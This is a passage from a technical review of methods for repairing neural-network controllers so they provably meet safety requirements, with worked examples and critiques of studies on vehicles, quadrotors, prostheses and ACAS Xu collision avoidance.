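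The method adjusts the weight $\lambda$, up to a maximum, to keep the safety term at a fixed fraction of the reinforcement learning loss. The weight therefore increases as the violation shrinks. This partly counteracts the flattening of a squared penalty near the limit, which causes training to stop short of it.

To save memory, Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into segments. They use the box at the end of one segment as the start of the next, and calculate gradients only through the last segment. In a test on one region of a vehicle task with a 20-step horizon, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 187 to 26 seconds. But it leaves out the effect of the parameters on actions in earlier segments. If the mistake is in one of those actions, as it is for the car that brakes too late, the safety gradient may not correct it. The reinforcement learning part of the loss or training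 at shorter horizons could still correct it, but Wu and colleagues do not test how much the missing gradients matter.

Some initial regions remained unverified even after this training. Wu and colleagues group these regions by the obstacle the system might hit when starting from them, and fine-tune a separate copy of the controller for each group. The system chooses a copy based on its initial state and uses it for the whole run. This helps with repair because the first controller stays in use for the regions where it has already been verified, and fine-tuning a copy for one group cannot invalidate the proof for another. The drawbacks are that the system must store several networks and may respond differently to the same state in two different runs.

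| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Controllers | Best other method | Mean reward (best other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 1 | 8 steps | 214 (383) |
| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 2 | 13 steps | 401 (393) |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 4 | 14 steps | 401 (411) |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 2 | 8 steps | 364 (374) |
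| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | several | 4 steps | 122 (145) |

The verified horizons are much longer than those of the five other safe reinforcement learning methods in the comparison, partly because those methods do not train for verification. The horizons are still short. The quadrotors update every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. In simulations from ten million initial states, the controllers stayed safe for the full 500 steps, but the certificates do not cover that many steps. The certificates also apply only to the small neural networks that Wu and colleagues used as models of the plants.

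Using several controllers made the most difference on the three-dimensional quadrotor, where a single controller passed for about 75 per cent of the initial regions, compared with about 97 per cent on the two planar tasks. The reward was furthest behind in lane following, at 44 per cent below that of the best other method. Wu and colleagues do not compare the final actions with those of the pretrained controller, so the results do not show how much of its behaviour was kept.

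### Training controllers that are easier to verify

A reachability loss can also reward narrow reachable sets, which helps when a controller is already safe but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. Chaudhury and colleagues use a loss that includes the volume of the computed box at every step, the distance to the goal, and penalties for touching obstacles. They trained two controllers for a simple vehicle, with weights of 4 and 0.05 on the volume. The vehicles followed almost identical paths, but the computed sets were much tighter with the larger weight. This suggests that a repair might remove some false alarms with little change to the controller's behaviour, although Chaudhury and colleagues trained both controllers from random parameters instead of repairing one to get the other.

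They calculate the gradient through CROWN's linear bounds instead of estimating it from small parameter changes. This matters more for larger networks. Their vehicle controller has three hidden layers and about 1,200 parameters, so testing each parameter in both directions would take some 2,400 reachability computations per update. Randomly changing all the parameters at once takes only two, but the estimate is noisy. On Wang and colleagues' oscillator, exact gradients reduced the training time from 188 to 45 seconds. On the vehicle task, the controller that Chaudhury and colleagues trained with estimated gradients performed poorly. With CROWN, a neural controller reached the goal in 24 steps, and all its computed sets avoided both obstacles. A linear controller also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its computed sets touched one of them, so it was not proven safe.

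Chaudhury and colleagues' largest test used a quadrotor model with six state variables and two obstacles. The loss penalized sets inside an obstacle and also sets within one unit of it, so that training would push the sets past the boundary and leave a safety margin. After 3,000 rounds, the computed sets stayed clear of both obstacles for 20 steps. This took one controller, whereas Wu and colleagues needed several for their quadrotors, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Chaudhury and colleagues model the aircraft as a single point that accelerates along three axes, with drag and some coupling between the axes, and leave out its tilt.

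Shen and Chou use a loss that contains no unsafe set. The first part measures how well a neural controller imitates an existing controller and tracks its trajectories. The second is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{t}\sum_{j}w_{t,j}\Bigr),$$

where $w_{t,j}$ is the width of the reachable set in state variable $j$ at step $t$. Adding the widths avoids a weakness of volume, which can be tiny if a set is very thin in one direction and very long in another. The logarithm keeps the gradients manageable when some sets are much larger than others. Like Wu and colleagues, Shen and Chou gradually lengthen the horizon. At the same time, they reduce the size of the initial set from a large starting value to the intended one.

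Shen and Chou do not report starting from an already trained neural controller. They tested the method on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object and on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Across 1,000 random initial sets per task, the controllers had much smaller reachable sets than those from ordinary training and performed only slightly worse. Small reachable sets do not ensure safety by themselves, since a controller could follow a very predictable path into a wall. In Shen and Chou's system, a separate planner chooses a path around the obstacles. Correcting a real violation in a controller without a planner would also require a loss term for the unsafe set.

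Longer horizons remained difficult even after this training. On the quadrotor, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the volume estimated from simulations at the original horizon, and 18.6 times when the horizon was five times as long. These figures exclude the 42 per cent of trajectories for which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced this share to 24 per cent and the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2.

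Shen and Chou also computed reachable sets for six linked quadrotors with a total of 72 state variables. Computing the sets over 100 steps took about 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor, only slightly longer than for one quadrotor. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Shen and Chou did not train or repair a controller for this system, which has far more state variables than those in the other tests. But the result shows that computing time need not prevent such training, provided that the bounds stay tight.

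All these methods need a reliable plant model. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a controller together with a model learned from data. They measure the model's errors on separate data and use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to derive margins that cover a new error with a chosen probability. The verifier adds these margins to its reachable sets. A second neural network approximates the margins so the training algorithm can calculate gradients through the whole process. In seven tests, including cart-pole and drone control, the controllers had stronger guarantees than controllers trained with other methods and still earned high rewards. But the guarantee is that a run will be safe with high probability, not that every run of the model is safe.

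### Starting from a trained controller

Most recent studies train new controllers. Repair may be harder in one respect, because a trained controller can react strongly to the state, which can make its reachable sets large from the start. Chaudhury and colleagues begin with random parameters close to zero, so their first controllers barely react to the state and their reachable sets probably stay small. In Wang and colleagues' cruise-control test, the controller from ordinary reinforcement learning was safe in 99.8 per cent of simulations, but its computed reachable set grew uncontrollably after about ten steps. Wang and colleagues used this controller only for comparison. Repairing it with a 50-step loss would begin with sets too large to provide a useful gradient.

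Lengthening the horizon gradually should help, because the first few sets are still small enough to train on. Once training has tightened them, the next step starts from a smaller box. Wu and colleagues' results support this approach for pretrained controllers, but don't separate the effect of the growing horizon from the rest of their method.

Retraining only part of the controller could also keep the sets small. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) uses a loss with an imitation term and a width term to train robots that act on camera images. It keeps the mapping from images to a short list of numbers fixed and trains only the small network that turns those numbers into actions. The sets then pass through only a few layers, so less error builds up. However, the method bounds the robot's possible actions, not the states it will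 reach. To repair the closed loop, the calculation would also have to follow those actions through the plant model and account for how each new state changes the next image.

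## How can repair be constrained to keep behaviour that is already safe?

Constrained optimisation looks for the smallest change that removes a violation, subject to conditions that protect the behaviour worth keeping.

### The constrained problem

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the original controller and $\theta$ those of the repaired one. The problem is

$$\min_\theta\; D(\theta,\theta_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i(\theta)\le 0,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

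Here $D$ measures how much the repair changes the controller's parameters or actions. Each $c_i$ measures how far the controller is from meeting one requirement, and is zero or negative when the controller meets that requirement. Some constraints describe the failure that the repair has to remove, and others describe behaviour to protect, such as staying safe when starting from initial states that the verifier has already certified.

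The main solution methods give different results in the earlier example, with the plant $x'=x+u$ and the controller $u=-\theta x$. The smallest repair raises $\theta$ from 0.3 to 0.4. A solver that treats the safety limit as a hard constraint returns exactly 0.4, whereas the quadratic penalty with a weight of 9 stops at 0.39.

The augmented Lagrangian method closes this gap by adding another term, proportional to the violation itself. After each round of optimisation, it raises this term's weight according to the remaining violation. With a quadratic weight of 1, the first three rounds give 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875, so each round halves the remaining gap.

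A logarithmic barrier approaches the limit from the safe side. It adds $-\mu\log(\theta-0.4)$ to the objective, which grows without bound as $\theta$ falls towards 0.4. The minimum is at $\theta=0.437$ for $\mu=0.01$ and at $\theta=0.405$ for $\mu=0.001$. But the logarithm is undefined at the original value of 0.3, so the optimisation cannot start from a violated constraint. A barrier is therefore better suited to protecting behaviour that is already safe than to correcting a failure.

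| Method | Result in the example | What holds if the solver stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0.400 | Any feasible solution found so far meets the constraints, but may change more than necessary |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 9 | 0.390 | Nothing; constraints may still be violated |
| Augmented Lagrangian, five rounds | 0.397 | Nothing; constraints may still be violated |
| Logarithmic barrier, $\mu=0.01$ | 0.437 | The constraints hold, if the search started inside them and rejected every step that left |

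Even a hard constraint guarantees safe behaviour only for the states and control steps it covers. A controller constrained at a thousand sampled states may still fail at a state between them, or at the next control step if the constraints cover only one.

Finding the smallest repair can be difficult even without a neural network. Kresse and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest change to a strategy is NP-complete in games with finitely many states. Their procedure therefore accepts a larger repair than necessary if its search runs out of time.

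### Why one step is easier than several

Suppose the repair may change only the last layer of the network. The action is then $u=W\varphi(x)+b$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the output of the hidden layers. For a fixed state $x$, $\varphi(x)$ is a fixed list of numbers. If the plant is affine in the action, the next state is

$$x'=f(x)+g(x)\bigl(W\varphi(x)+b\bigr),$$

which is linear in $W$ and $b$ apart from a constant. If the unsafe set lies behind a flat wall, safety at this state is a single linear inequality. With a suitable measure of change, the problem is convex, which means that every point between two feasible solutions is also feasible. Standard solvers handle such problems reliably.

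Two common complications require yes-or-no variables. If an obstacle has several sides, the solver must choose which side the next state should be on. Changing an earlier layer can also switch the ReLUs after it from one linear piece to the other. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) therefore formulates repair as a mixed-integer quadratic programme that adjusts the weights of one layer to minimise the original training loss, subject to hard constraints on the network's outputs.

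Over two steps, the problem is no longer linear even if only the last layer changes. The weights determine the first new state, which passes through the hidden layers and meets the same weights again. In the example, $x'=(1-\theta)x$, so the state after $k$ steps is

$$x_k=(1-\theta)^k x_0,$$

a polynomial of degree $k$ in $\theta$. Suppose the state starts at 1 and must be at least 0.25 after two steps. This requires $(1-\theta)^2\ge 0.25$, which holds for $\theta\le0.5$ and for $\theta\ge1.5$ but nowhere in between. The midpoint between the two intervals, $\theta=1$, is the worst choice of all, because it sends the state straight to zero.

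A gradient method can get stuck here. If it starts at $\theta=1.1$, the constraint pushes $\theta$ up towards 1.5. If a limit on the action also requires $\theta\le1.2$, the search stops at 1.2 and fails, although $\theta=0.5$ satisfies both requirements. Over 50 steps, the polynomial has degree 50, and a real controller has many weights and ReLUs instead of a single parameter.

### Provable repair of static networks

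Hard constraints have been used to repair static networks, which map an input to an output without controlling a plant over time. The repaired network must map every input in a given set to an output in another given set. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that meet this requirement by keeping each ReLU on one of its linear pieces throughout the input set, which turns the repair into a linear programme. One of these methods, APRNN, covers a whole box of inputs by including constraints for every corner. A box in 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners, and repairing a network over one such box took APRNN more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory.

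APRNN changes only the last few layers, because a change further forward could switch later ReLUs. Ma and colleagues argue that this forces large changes on those layers and can ruin the network's performance on other inputs. Their method, ProRepair, changes the early layers instead:

1. It uses linear bounds to look for an input in the set that badly violates the requirement.
2. It takes the hidden-layer values at this input and searches nearby for a small box of values that the later layers are certain to turn into correct outputs. This box is part of the preimage of the correct outputs.
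3. It trains the early layers until the input's hidden values move into the box, leaving the later layers unchanged.
4. It verifies the whole input set, splits the parts that fail and repeats the process on them.

The verification in the last step provides the guarantee, so the training before it can be approximate. ProRepair established a required property in all 36 networks tested for aircraft collision avoidance, taking between 1 and 21 seconds per network, while APRNN succeeded on eight. Ma and colleagues did not measure how accurate the networks remained after repair because the training and test data are not public.

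In tests on classifiers of handwritten digits, each repair used 100 corrupted images. Averaged over 15 kinds of corruption, one network's accuracy on new corrupted images rose from 75.3 to 88.1 per cent after repair with ProRepair, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3 to 95.6 per cent. REASSURE, a method that builds a separate patch for each faulty input, left accuracy on clean images unchanged but raised accuracy on new corrupted images only to 75.4 per cent. Very local repairs can therefore preserve existing behaviour almost perfectly but leave similar faults in place. In a controller, such a repair could correct the behaviour at the counterexample but not in the states around it.

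A static guarantee covers only the controller's action in each state. It proves the closed loop safe only if the required actions keep the system safe, as they do when they come from a control envelope.

### Safe-by-Repair: correcting one counterexample

Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Safe-by-Repair*, use hard constraints to repair a controller in a closed loop. They start with a set of initial states from which the controller is known to be safe for $T$ steps, and a counterexample outside this set from which the next state is unsafe. They aim to correct the counterexample with the smallest change in parameters while keeping the initial set safe.

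The method requires a particular kind of ReLU network, called a two-level lattice. For a single action, it computes

$$u(x)=\max_{j}\;\min_{i\in s_j}\;(w_i x+b_i).$$

The network evaluates a list of linear functions, takes the smallest value in each group $s_j$ and outputs the largest of these minima, so its output at any state equals one of the linear functions. The weights of these functions appear directly among the network's parameters, whereas in an ordinary network the same weight usually affects many linear pieces.

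The repair solves two convex problems. The local one finds the function active at the counterexample and makes the smallest change to its weights that makes the next state safe. The global one adjusts the other functions so that the network selects the corrected function at the counterexample. This requires the corrected function to be the smallest in its group and every other group to contain a function with a smaller or equal value.

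Both problems include a constraint that protects the verified set. It relies on a bound on how far the system can move:

$$\|x_T-x_0\|\;\le\;\beta\sum_{k=0}^{T}L^k .$$

Here $\beta$ limits the movement in one step, and $L$ limits how much a difference between two states can grow per step. Both increase with the size of the controller's weights. If the right-hand side is smaller than the distance from the verified set to the unsafe set, no trajectory from the verified set can become unsafe within $T$ steps. The solver can therefore preserve safety by limiting the weights, without computing the trajectories.

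Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on a model of a four-wheel car that moves at 0.3 m/s and chooses a steering action every 0.01 seconds. They trained a network with 50 linear functions on 1,850 examples, after deliberately corrupting 25 of them near the unsafe set. The car crossed the boundary after two steps when it started one millimetre away. The two optimisation problems took 1.9 and 6.5 seconds to solve, and the repaired car stayed safe in a 50-step simulation.

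This is weak evidence that the method preserves safety. The verified set was at least 3.25 metres from the unsafe set, and the protection covered seven steps. The car can travel only about two centimetres in that time, so no controller could have driven it into the unsafe set. The distance bound is also loose. With the constants from the test, $\beta=0.0865$ and $L=1.42$, it allows a movement of about 3.2 over seven steps and 4.6 over eight, so it could not have protected the set for an eighth step.

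The test also goes slightly beyond the formal method, which constrains only the next state. Steering changes the car's heading first and its distance from the boundary one step later, so that constraint alone could not have corrected this failure. Santa Cruz and colleagues do not explain how they adapted it.

One suggested approach alternates repair with a verifier that supplies new counterexamples. Each round would make at least one more state safe, but a continuous state space contains infinitely many states, and correcting one may not fix the whole unsafe region around it.

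### Repair with a predictive model

Many requirements concern quantities that the controller does not output, such as the pressure on a prosthesis wearer's foot. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) includes such requirements in the repair by using a differentiable model that predicts the quantity from the state and action. The method, SARP, minimises the squared difference between the new and original actions, subject to limits on the predicted quantity. It can change several layers and handle activation functions other than ReLU.

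SARP solves this problem with an augmented Lagrangian and gradient descent, and stops when every training sample satisfies the constraints. Because it checks only the samples, it doesn't guarantee that the states between them do too. Majd and colleagues suggest then running a reachability tool and adding any violating states to the training samples.

In one test, a simulated robot drove through a hospital and sensed its surroundings with ten range readings. Majd and colleagues trained the original controller on half an hour of human demonstrations and the model that predicts collisions on three hours of random driving. They then compared two versions of SARP with two safe reinforcement learning methods, all starting from the same controller.

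| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Safe samples | Additional simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 68.7% | 74.4% | none |
| SARP, quadratic penalty only | 89.8% | 92.7% | 3 h |
| SARP, augmented Lagrangian | 98.1% | 97.8% | 3 h |
| Reinforcement learning, short training | 72.1–78.2% | 97.2–99.8% | 3–6 h |
| Reinforcement learning, long training | 90.4–96.8% | 99.4–99.9% | 18–33 h |

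The augmented Lagrangian clearly outperformed the quadratic penalty, as the one-parameter example suggests. However, 2.2 per cent of the test samples were still unsafe, even though the repair was meant to continue until all the training samples passed. The longer-trained reinforcement learning controllers were safer, but SARP needed much less driving and reached the goal slightly more often.

The accuracy of the predictive model mainly affected whether runs reached the goal. At least 94 per cent of samples remained safe with every collision model tested, but fewer than 90 per cent of runs reached the goal when the model's accuracy fell below 96 per cent. When a model wrongly predicts a collision, the repair changes an action that was already safe, as it does when a verifier raises a false alarm.

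Majd and colleagues measured how repair affected already safe behaviour in a controller for a lower-leg prosthesis. The controller planned the ankle angle for the next 30 steps, and the repair limited either the predicted heel pressure or how fast the angle changed. The repair corrected at least 99 per cent of the unsafe test samples. In states that had already been safe, the limit on pressure increased the controller's error in predicting the recorded ankle angles by 2 per cent when it received pressure readings and by 30 per cent when it did not. The limit on speed increased the error by 7 per cent. The error may have risen because the controller adjusts its actions before a problem arises, when the state still looks safe.

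The repaired prosthesis also kept the pressure within the limit in a walking test, but the test had only one participant. The prosthesis carries out only the first angle of each 30-step plan before making a new plan, so the constraint applies to a series of plans and does not check safety over 30 steps of the path that the closed loop follows.

### ISAR: protecting initial states

Requiring every initial state to be safe may leave the optimisation with no solution, because correcting the controller for some initial states can make it unsafe for others. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) therefore require only that the repair keep safe every initial region that the verifier has certified. Within that constraint, it corrects as many failing regions as it can. The original controller already meets the constraint,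 so a solution always exists, although it may be the original controller unchanged.

Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR) divides the initial set into regions, tries to verify each one, and runs simulations from 100 starting states in each. It protects the verified regions and tries to repair those where a simulation fails. Some regions fail verification but have no failed simulations, and ISAR neither protects nor repairs them.

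To repair a region $S$, ISAR tries to maximise

$$\frac1K\sum_{x\in \hat S}\rho(x,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{x\in \hat P}\log\rho(x,\theta),$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness degree of the run that starts from $x$, meaning its margin from violating the requirement. $\hat S$ contains $K$ sampled states from the region and $\hat P$ contains $N$ sampled states from the protected regions. The second term is a logarithmic barrier, which falls steeply when a protected run comes close to failing.

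Simulated annealing changes the parameters at random and keeps the changes that improve this value. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that worsen the value, which helps it escape poor local solutions. ISAR also rejects any change that makes a protected sample fail. Once it has repaired a region, it protects that region too. Because each protected run covers the whole horizon, the search accounts for effects many steps later without writing them as a polynomial.

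The verifier takes minutes per region, so it runs only before and after the search. During the search, ISAR protects only samples from each region, so a region verified as safe before the search could pass every simulation and still fail verification afterwards. This did not happen in either test.

One test used an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The other used a mountain car that has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, an earlier version of the work, give the following numbers of regions:

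| | Verified | Unverified, no failure found | Failing | Verified regions lost | Failing regions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Without barrier and safeguard | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 |
| With ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 |
| Mountain car, before | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Without barrier and safeguard | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 |
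| With ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 |

ISAR repaired 81.4 per cent of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5 per cent for the mountain car. A region counts as repaired if none of its samples fails, so a repaired region is not necessarily proven safe. For the underwater vehicle, the number of verified regions rose by only 32, so at least 698 of the 730 repairs are supported only by simulation. The mountain-car repairs are better supported, since at least 102 of the 123 also passed verification.

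The counts also show that ISAR protects only the regions that the verifier has proved safe. On the mountain car, 400 of the original failing regions still failed after the repair, but the total was 410. The other ten must come from the 11 regions that ISAR did not protect, because all the verified regions stayed verified. A less precise verifier would leave more safe regions unprotected.

Protection made little difference to the number of repairs on the underwater vehicle, but reduced it by a third on the mountain car. It also lengthened the search, from 27 to 1,560 seconds for the underwater vehicle and from 15 to 360 seconds for the mountain car. The number of simulations can grow with the square of the number of regions. Both tests varied only two state variables in the initial set, and dividing a space with more variables in the same way would produce far more regions.

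The 2025 comparison also includes STLGym, which retrains a controller with the robustness degree as its reward. It repaired up to 81.3 per cent of the underwater vehicle's failing regions, but some previously verified regions could no longer be verified. On the mountain car, its most successful version repaired 23.9 per cent of the failing regions, but 89.1 per cent of the previously verified regions could no longer be verified. A related method that adds a record of the system's progress to the state repaired 27.3 per cent of the failing regions.

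Two further methods imitated a planner that recomputes the best actions at every step. One was the mixed-integer method from 2021, which here changed only the last layer. The other retrained the whole network while trying to keep the parameters close to their original values. On the underwater vehicle, neither method lost any verified regions, but both repaired fewer regions than ISAR. On the mountain car, they repaired only 4.8 and 6.7 per cent and lost about nine in ten of the verified regions. The mountain car results partly reflect a lack of training data, because the planner reached the hilltop from only two of the 8,173 failed starting states, which gave the two methods just 220 data points to learn from.

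### Measuring what a repair preserves

Parameter distance is convenient for an optimiser, but it can be a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. In the earlier closed loop $x'=(1-\theta)x$, the state starts at $x=1$ and must satisfy $|x|\le2$. With $\theta=1.99$, the state alternates in sign and shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so the controller is safe for all time. Raising $\theta$ to 2.01 changes both the parameter and the first action by only about 1 per cent, but the state then grows by 1 per cent per step and leaves the safe set at step 70.

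A large parameter change may not affect a network's outputs. For example, multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 leaves every output the same. Lu and colleagues also point out that small parameter changes do not ensure that a network keeps its correct behaviour, and the mountain-car results for the method that tries to keep parameters close to their original values are consistent with this.

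Changes in action are easier to interpret, but the average change can hide how much of the controller's behaviour a repair has altered. In a cruise-control test by Kresse and colleagues, exact edits to individual cells changed the action in 8.2 per cent of the controller's behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning of ReLU networks changed it in 47.8 per cent. The average change was 0.036 in both cases. The original controllers were different, so the test is not a clean comparison of the two methods, but it shows why the share of changed actions and the average change should both be reported. Both figures combine changes in unsafe states, which are the purpose of the repair, with changes in states that were already safe. Majd and colleagues measure changes in the already safe states separately.

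Reward measures performance and may improve when behaviour changes. The exact edits raised the average reward in the cruise-control test from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repaired controllers did the task better because they behaved differently from the originals. Reward can also stay stable when gains from some initial states offset losses from others.

The most direct measure of preserved safety is the number of initial regions that remain verified, but it depends on the verifier. The nine regions that the underwater vehicle lost without protection had no failures in simulation, so they may still be safe even though the verifier can no longer prove it. The count also doesn't measure how the system behaves while it stays safe. If a repair made the vehicle swerve between the two limits instead of following the pipe smoothly, all its verified regions would remain verified, but an operator might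 consider the repair a failure.

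## Does repairing a collision-avoidance network make the aircraft safe?

Researchers often test network repair on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn. The original design stores this advice in lookup tables of more than two gigabytes, too large for many existing aircraft computers. Neural networks can approximate the tables in about three megabytes (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*).

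Most of these networks violate at least one of the safety properties researchers have written for them, and repair methods can now remove the violations quickly. But each property concerns a single advisory, while avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories and depends on how both aircraft move.

### Forty-five networks and ten properties

The system has 45 networks and switches between them according to the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score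 and chooses again every second.

Each of the ten properties specifies a box of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. Property 3, for example, requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, so "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The properties are still a standard test for verifiers that examine networks in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 checks of these properties, four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each.

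In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2022), Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that 35 of the 45 networks violated at least one property that applied to them. Other studies count 36, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical rounding.

### Repairing the network on its own

Yang and colleagues apply reachability analysis to the network without the aircraft. They compute an output set, which contains every combination of scores the network can produce for inputs in a given box. Each round of the repair has four steps:

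1. Pass the input box through the network exactly, splitting it wherever a ReLU's input can be positive or negative. The network is linear, apart from a constant, on each of the resulting pieces.
2. Find where the outputs of each piece overlap the forbidden set, and trace the overlap back to the inputs that cause it.
3. Train the network to move the corners of these overlaps to permitted outputs.
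4. Compute the output set again, and stop if no overlap remains.

The training loss in step 3 is

$$L_u(\theta)=\sum_i\sum_k\sum_{y\in V_{ik}}\;\min_{\hat y\ \text{permitted}}\|y-\hat y\| ,$$

where $V_{ik}$ contains the corners of the $k$-th overlap for property $i$. Suppose "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, but it scores 1.0, a weak left turn scores 1.4 and the other turns score 3. The nearest permitted output gives both of the first two advisories a score of 1.2, at a distance of about 0.28. Training aims slightly beyond this boundary.

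The worst violation can lie between the corners, although Yang and colleagues argue that the corners always include it. Suppose that "clear of conflict" scores 1 throughout a piece, while weak left rises from 1 to 3 and weak right falls from 3 to 1. "Clear of conflict" ties with a turn at both ends, so the distance is zero there, but the network wrongly prefers it everywhere in between. The loss would be zero, so training would have nothing to reduce. The check in step 4 would still find the violation, so this weakness could stall a repair but could not produce a false certificate.

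To limit how much the repair changes, Yang and colleagues can add a second term:

$$\alpha L_u(\theta)+\beta L_c(\theta),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1 .$$

$L_c$ is the network's error on training data. The original ACAS Xu data are not public, so the training data here are 10,000 sampled inputs, with the unrepaired network's outputs as the correct answers. The stated aim is a minimal change in parameters, but $L_c$ compares outputs, which is a better measure of preserved behaviour.

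### Results on ACAS Xu

The comparison method was ART, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues published in 2020. ART trains on over-approximated output sets, which it can tighten. Accuracy in this test means agreement with the original network on 5,000 sampled inputs.

| Method | Networks repaired | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 94.87% | 88.74% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 96.23% | 90.38% |
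| Yang and colleagues, distance loss only | 35 of 35 | 99.74% | 98.66% |
| Yang and colleagues, both terms | 35 of 35 | 99.83% | 99.38% |

An accuracy of 99.83 per cent means the repaired network gave a different answer on only eight or nine of the 5,000 test inputs. The second term made little difference, and its result is slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues tried six settings for each network and kept the best. The distance loss alone worked with one setting and needed no training data.

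Exact output sets seem to explain much of the advantage over ART. During some of ART's repairs, accuracy fell below 20 per cent before recovering. On one network, ART also greatly changed the outputs for two properties that the network already satisfied, while Yang and colleagues' repair barely affected them.

The drawback of Yang and colleagues' method is that it can take much longer than ART. On two networks, whose properties had large input boxes, it took about two hours and one hour, while ART needed no more than 91 seconds for either. On the other 33, it averaged 66 seconds, compared with 71 for ART and 89 for ART with refinement. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every ReLU.

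An earlier preprint with the same title, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), used a somewhat different method, which corrected the forbidden outputs at the corners and added the corrected examples to the training data. Yang and colleagues tested it on networks they had trained for HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by ACAS Xu. Eleven of the 45 networks violated at least one of three properties, and the method repaired all eleven, nine of them in under a minute. The repairs changed accuracy by −0.3 to +2.3 percentage points.

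The preprint also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. Its networks choose the advisory with the highest score, whereas the ACAS Xu networks choose the one with the lowest. Yet two of its properties, which cover an intruder close ahead, require that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. As printed, they only stop the network from rating "clear of conflict" as the worst option, but the original property was meant to stop the network from choosing it. If the experiments used the properties in this form, the certificates for them don't prove that the network avoids choosing "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead.

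Repairing ACAS Xu properties has since become faster. ProRepair, for example, needs only seconds per network.

### Starting a rocket from its unsafe states

Yang and colleagues also repaired controllers for a simulated rocket that has to land on a moving barge. The controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, without a dataset of correct answers. Each received nine inputs, including the rocket's position, speed, tilt and previous action, and controlled the main engine's power and angle and the side thrusters. Two properties required at least one of the two steering controls to act against the tilt when the rocket leaned 6 to 20 degrees to one side while rotating in a particular direction.

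The repair again finds the input regions that lead to forbidden actions, but uses their corners as start states. It runs one training episode from each corner and gives a penalty of −30, the lowest reward in the original training, for every forbidden action. Training mixes the new experience with the old, and the repair then checks the network again. König and colleagues later used start states in a similar way, but took them from a closed-loop check.

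All 15 repairs, five for each of three controllers, removed the violations within two to six rounds and took between five and 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 cases and fell in the other four, by up to 16.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues call the losses trivial, which seems too generous for the largest one. According to the 2021 preprint, correcting a violation of one property sometimes caused a violation of the other. The two boxes are close together but require opposite actions, so a change in one could spread to the other.

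The training episodes simulate the rocket's motion, but the certificate does not cover it. Yang and colleagues verify which action the network chooses in the two boxes. They do not prove that the rocket stays upright or reaches the barge. Their evidence for the landing is the average reward over 1,000 simulated episodes.

### What the properties leave out

A property like Property 3 contributes little to preventing a collision, as a short calculation shows. The 2021 preprint has a version adapted for two aircraft flying towards each other. This version's input box covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 880 feet per second or more and the intruder at 860 or more. The aircraft therefore approach each other at about 1,740 feet per second at least. Even if they start 1,800 feet apart, they come within 500 feet of each other after about three quarters of a second.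 In that time, a strong turn of three degrees per second moves the ownship sideways by only about 13 feet.

If both aircraft are at the same altitude, a separation below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Every state in the box is then in the losing set, where no advisory can help, not even an immediate turn advised by a repaired network.

Property 2 has a different limitation, which is that removing a violation may not change the flight path. When the intruder is far away and much slower, the property forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score, which would make it the worst-rated advisory. The system acts only on the lowest score, so a network can violate this property and still give good advice.

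The distance loss also doesn't account for where a turn leads. In the example with scores of 1.0 and 1.4, it promotes the weak left turn because that turn already ranked second. If the intruder is about to pass on the left, a right turn might be safer, but the left turn still satisfies a property that only requires a turn.
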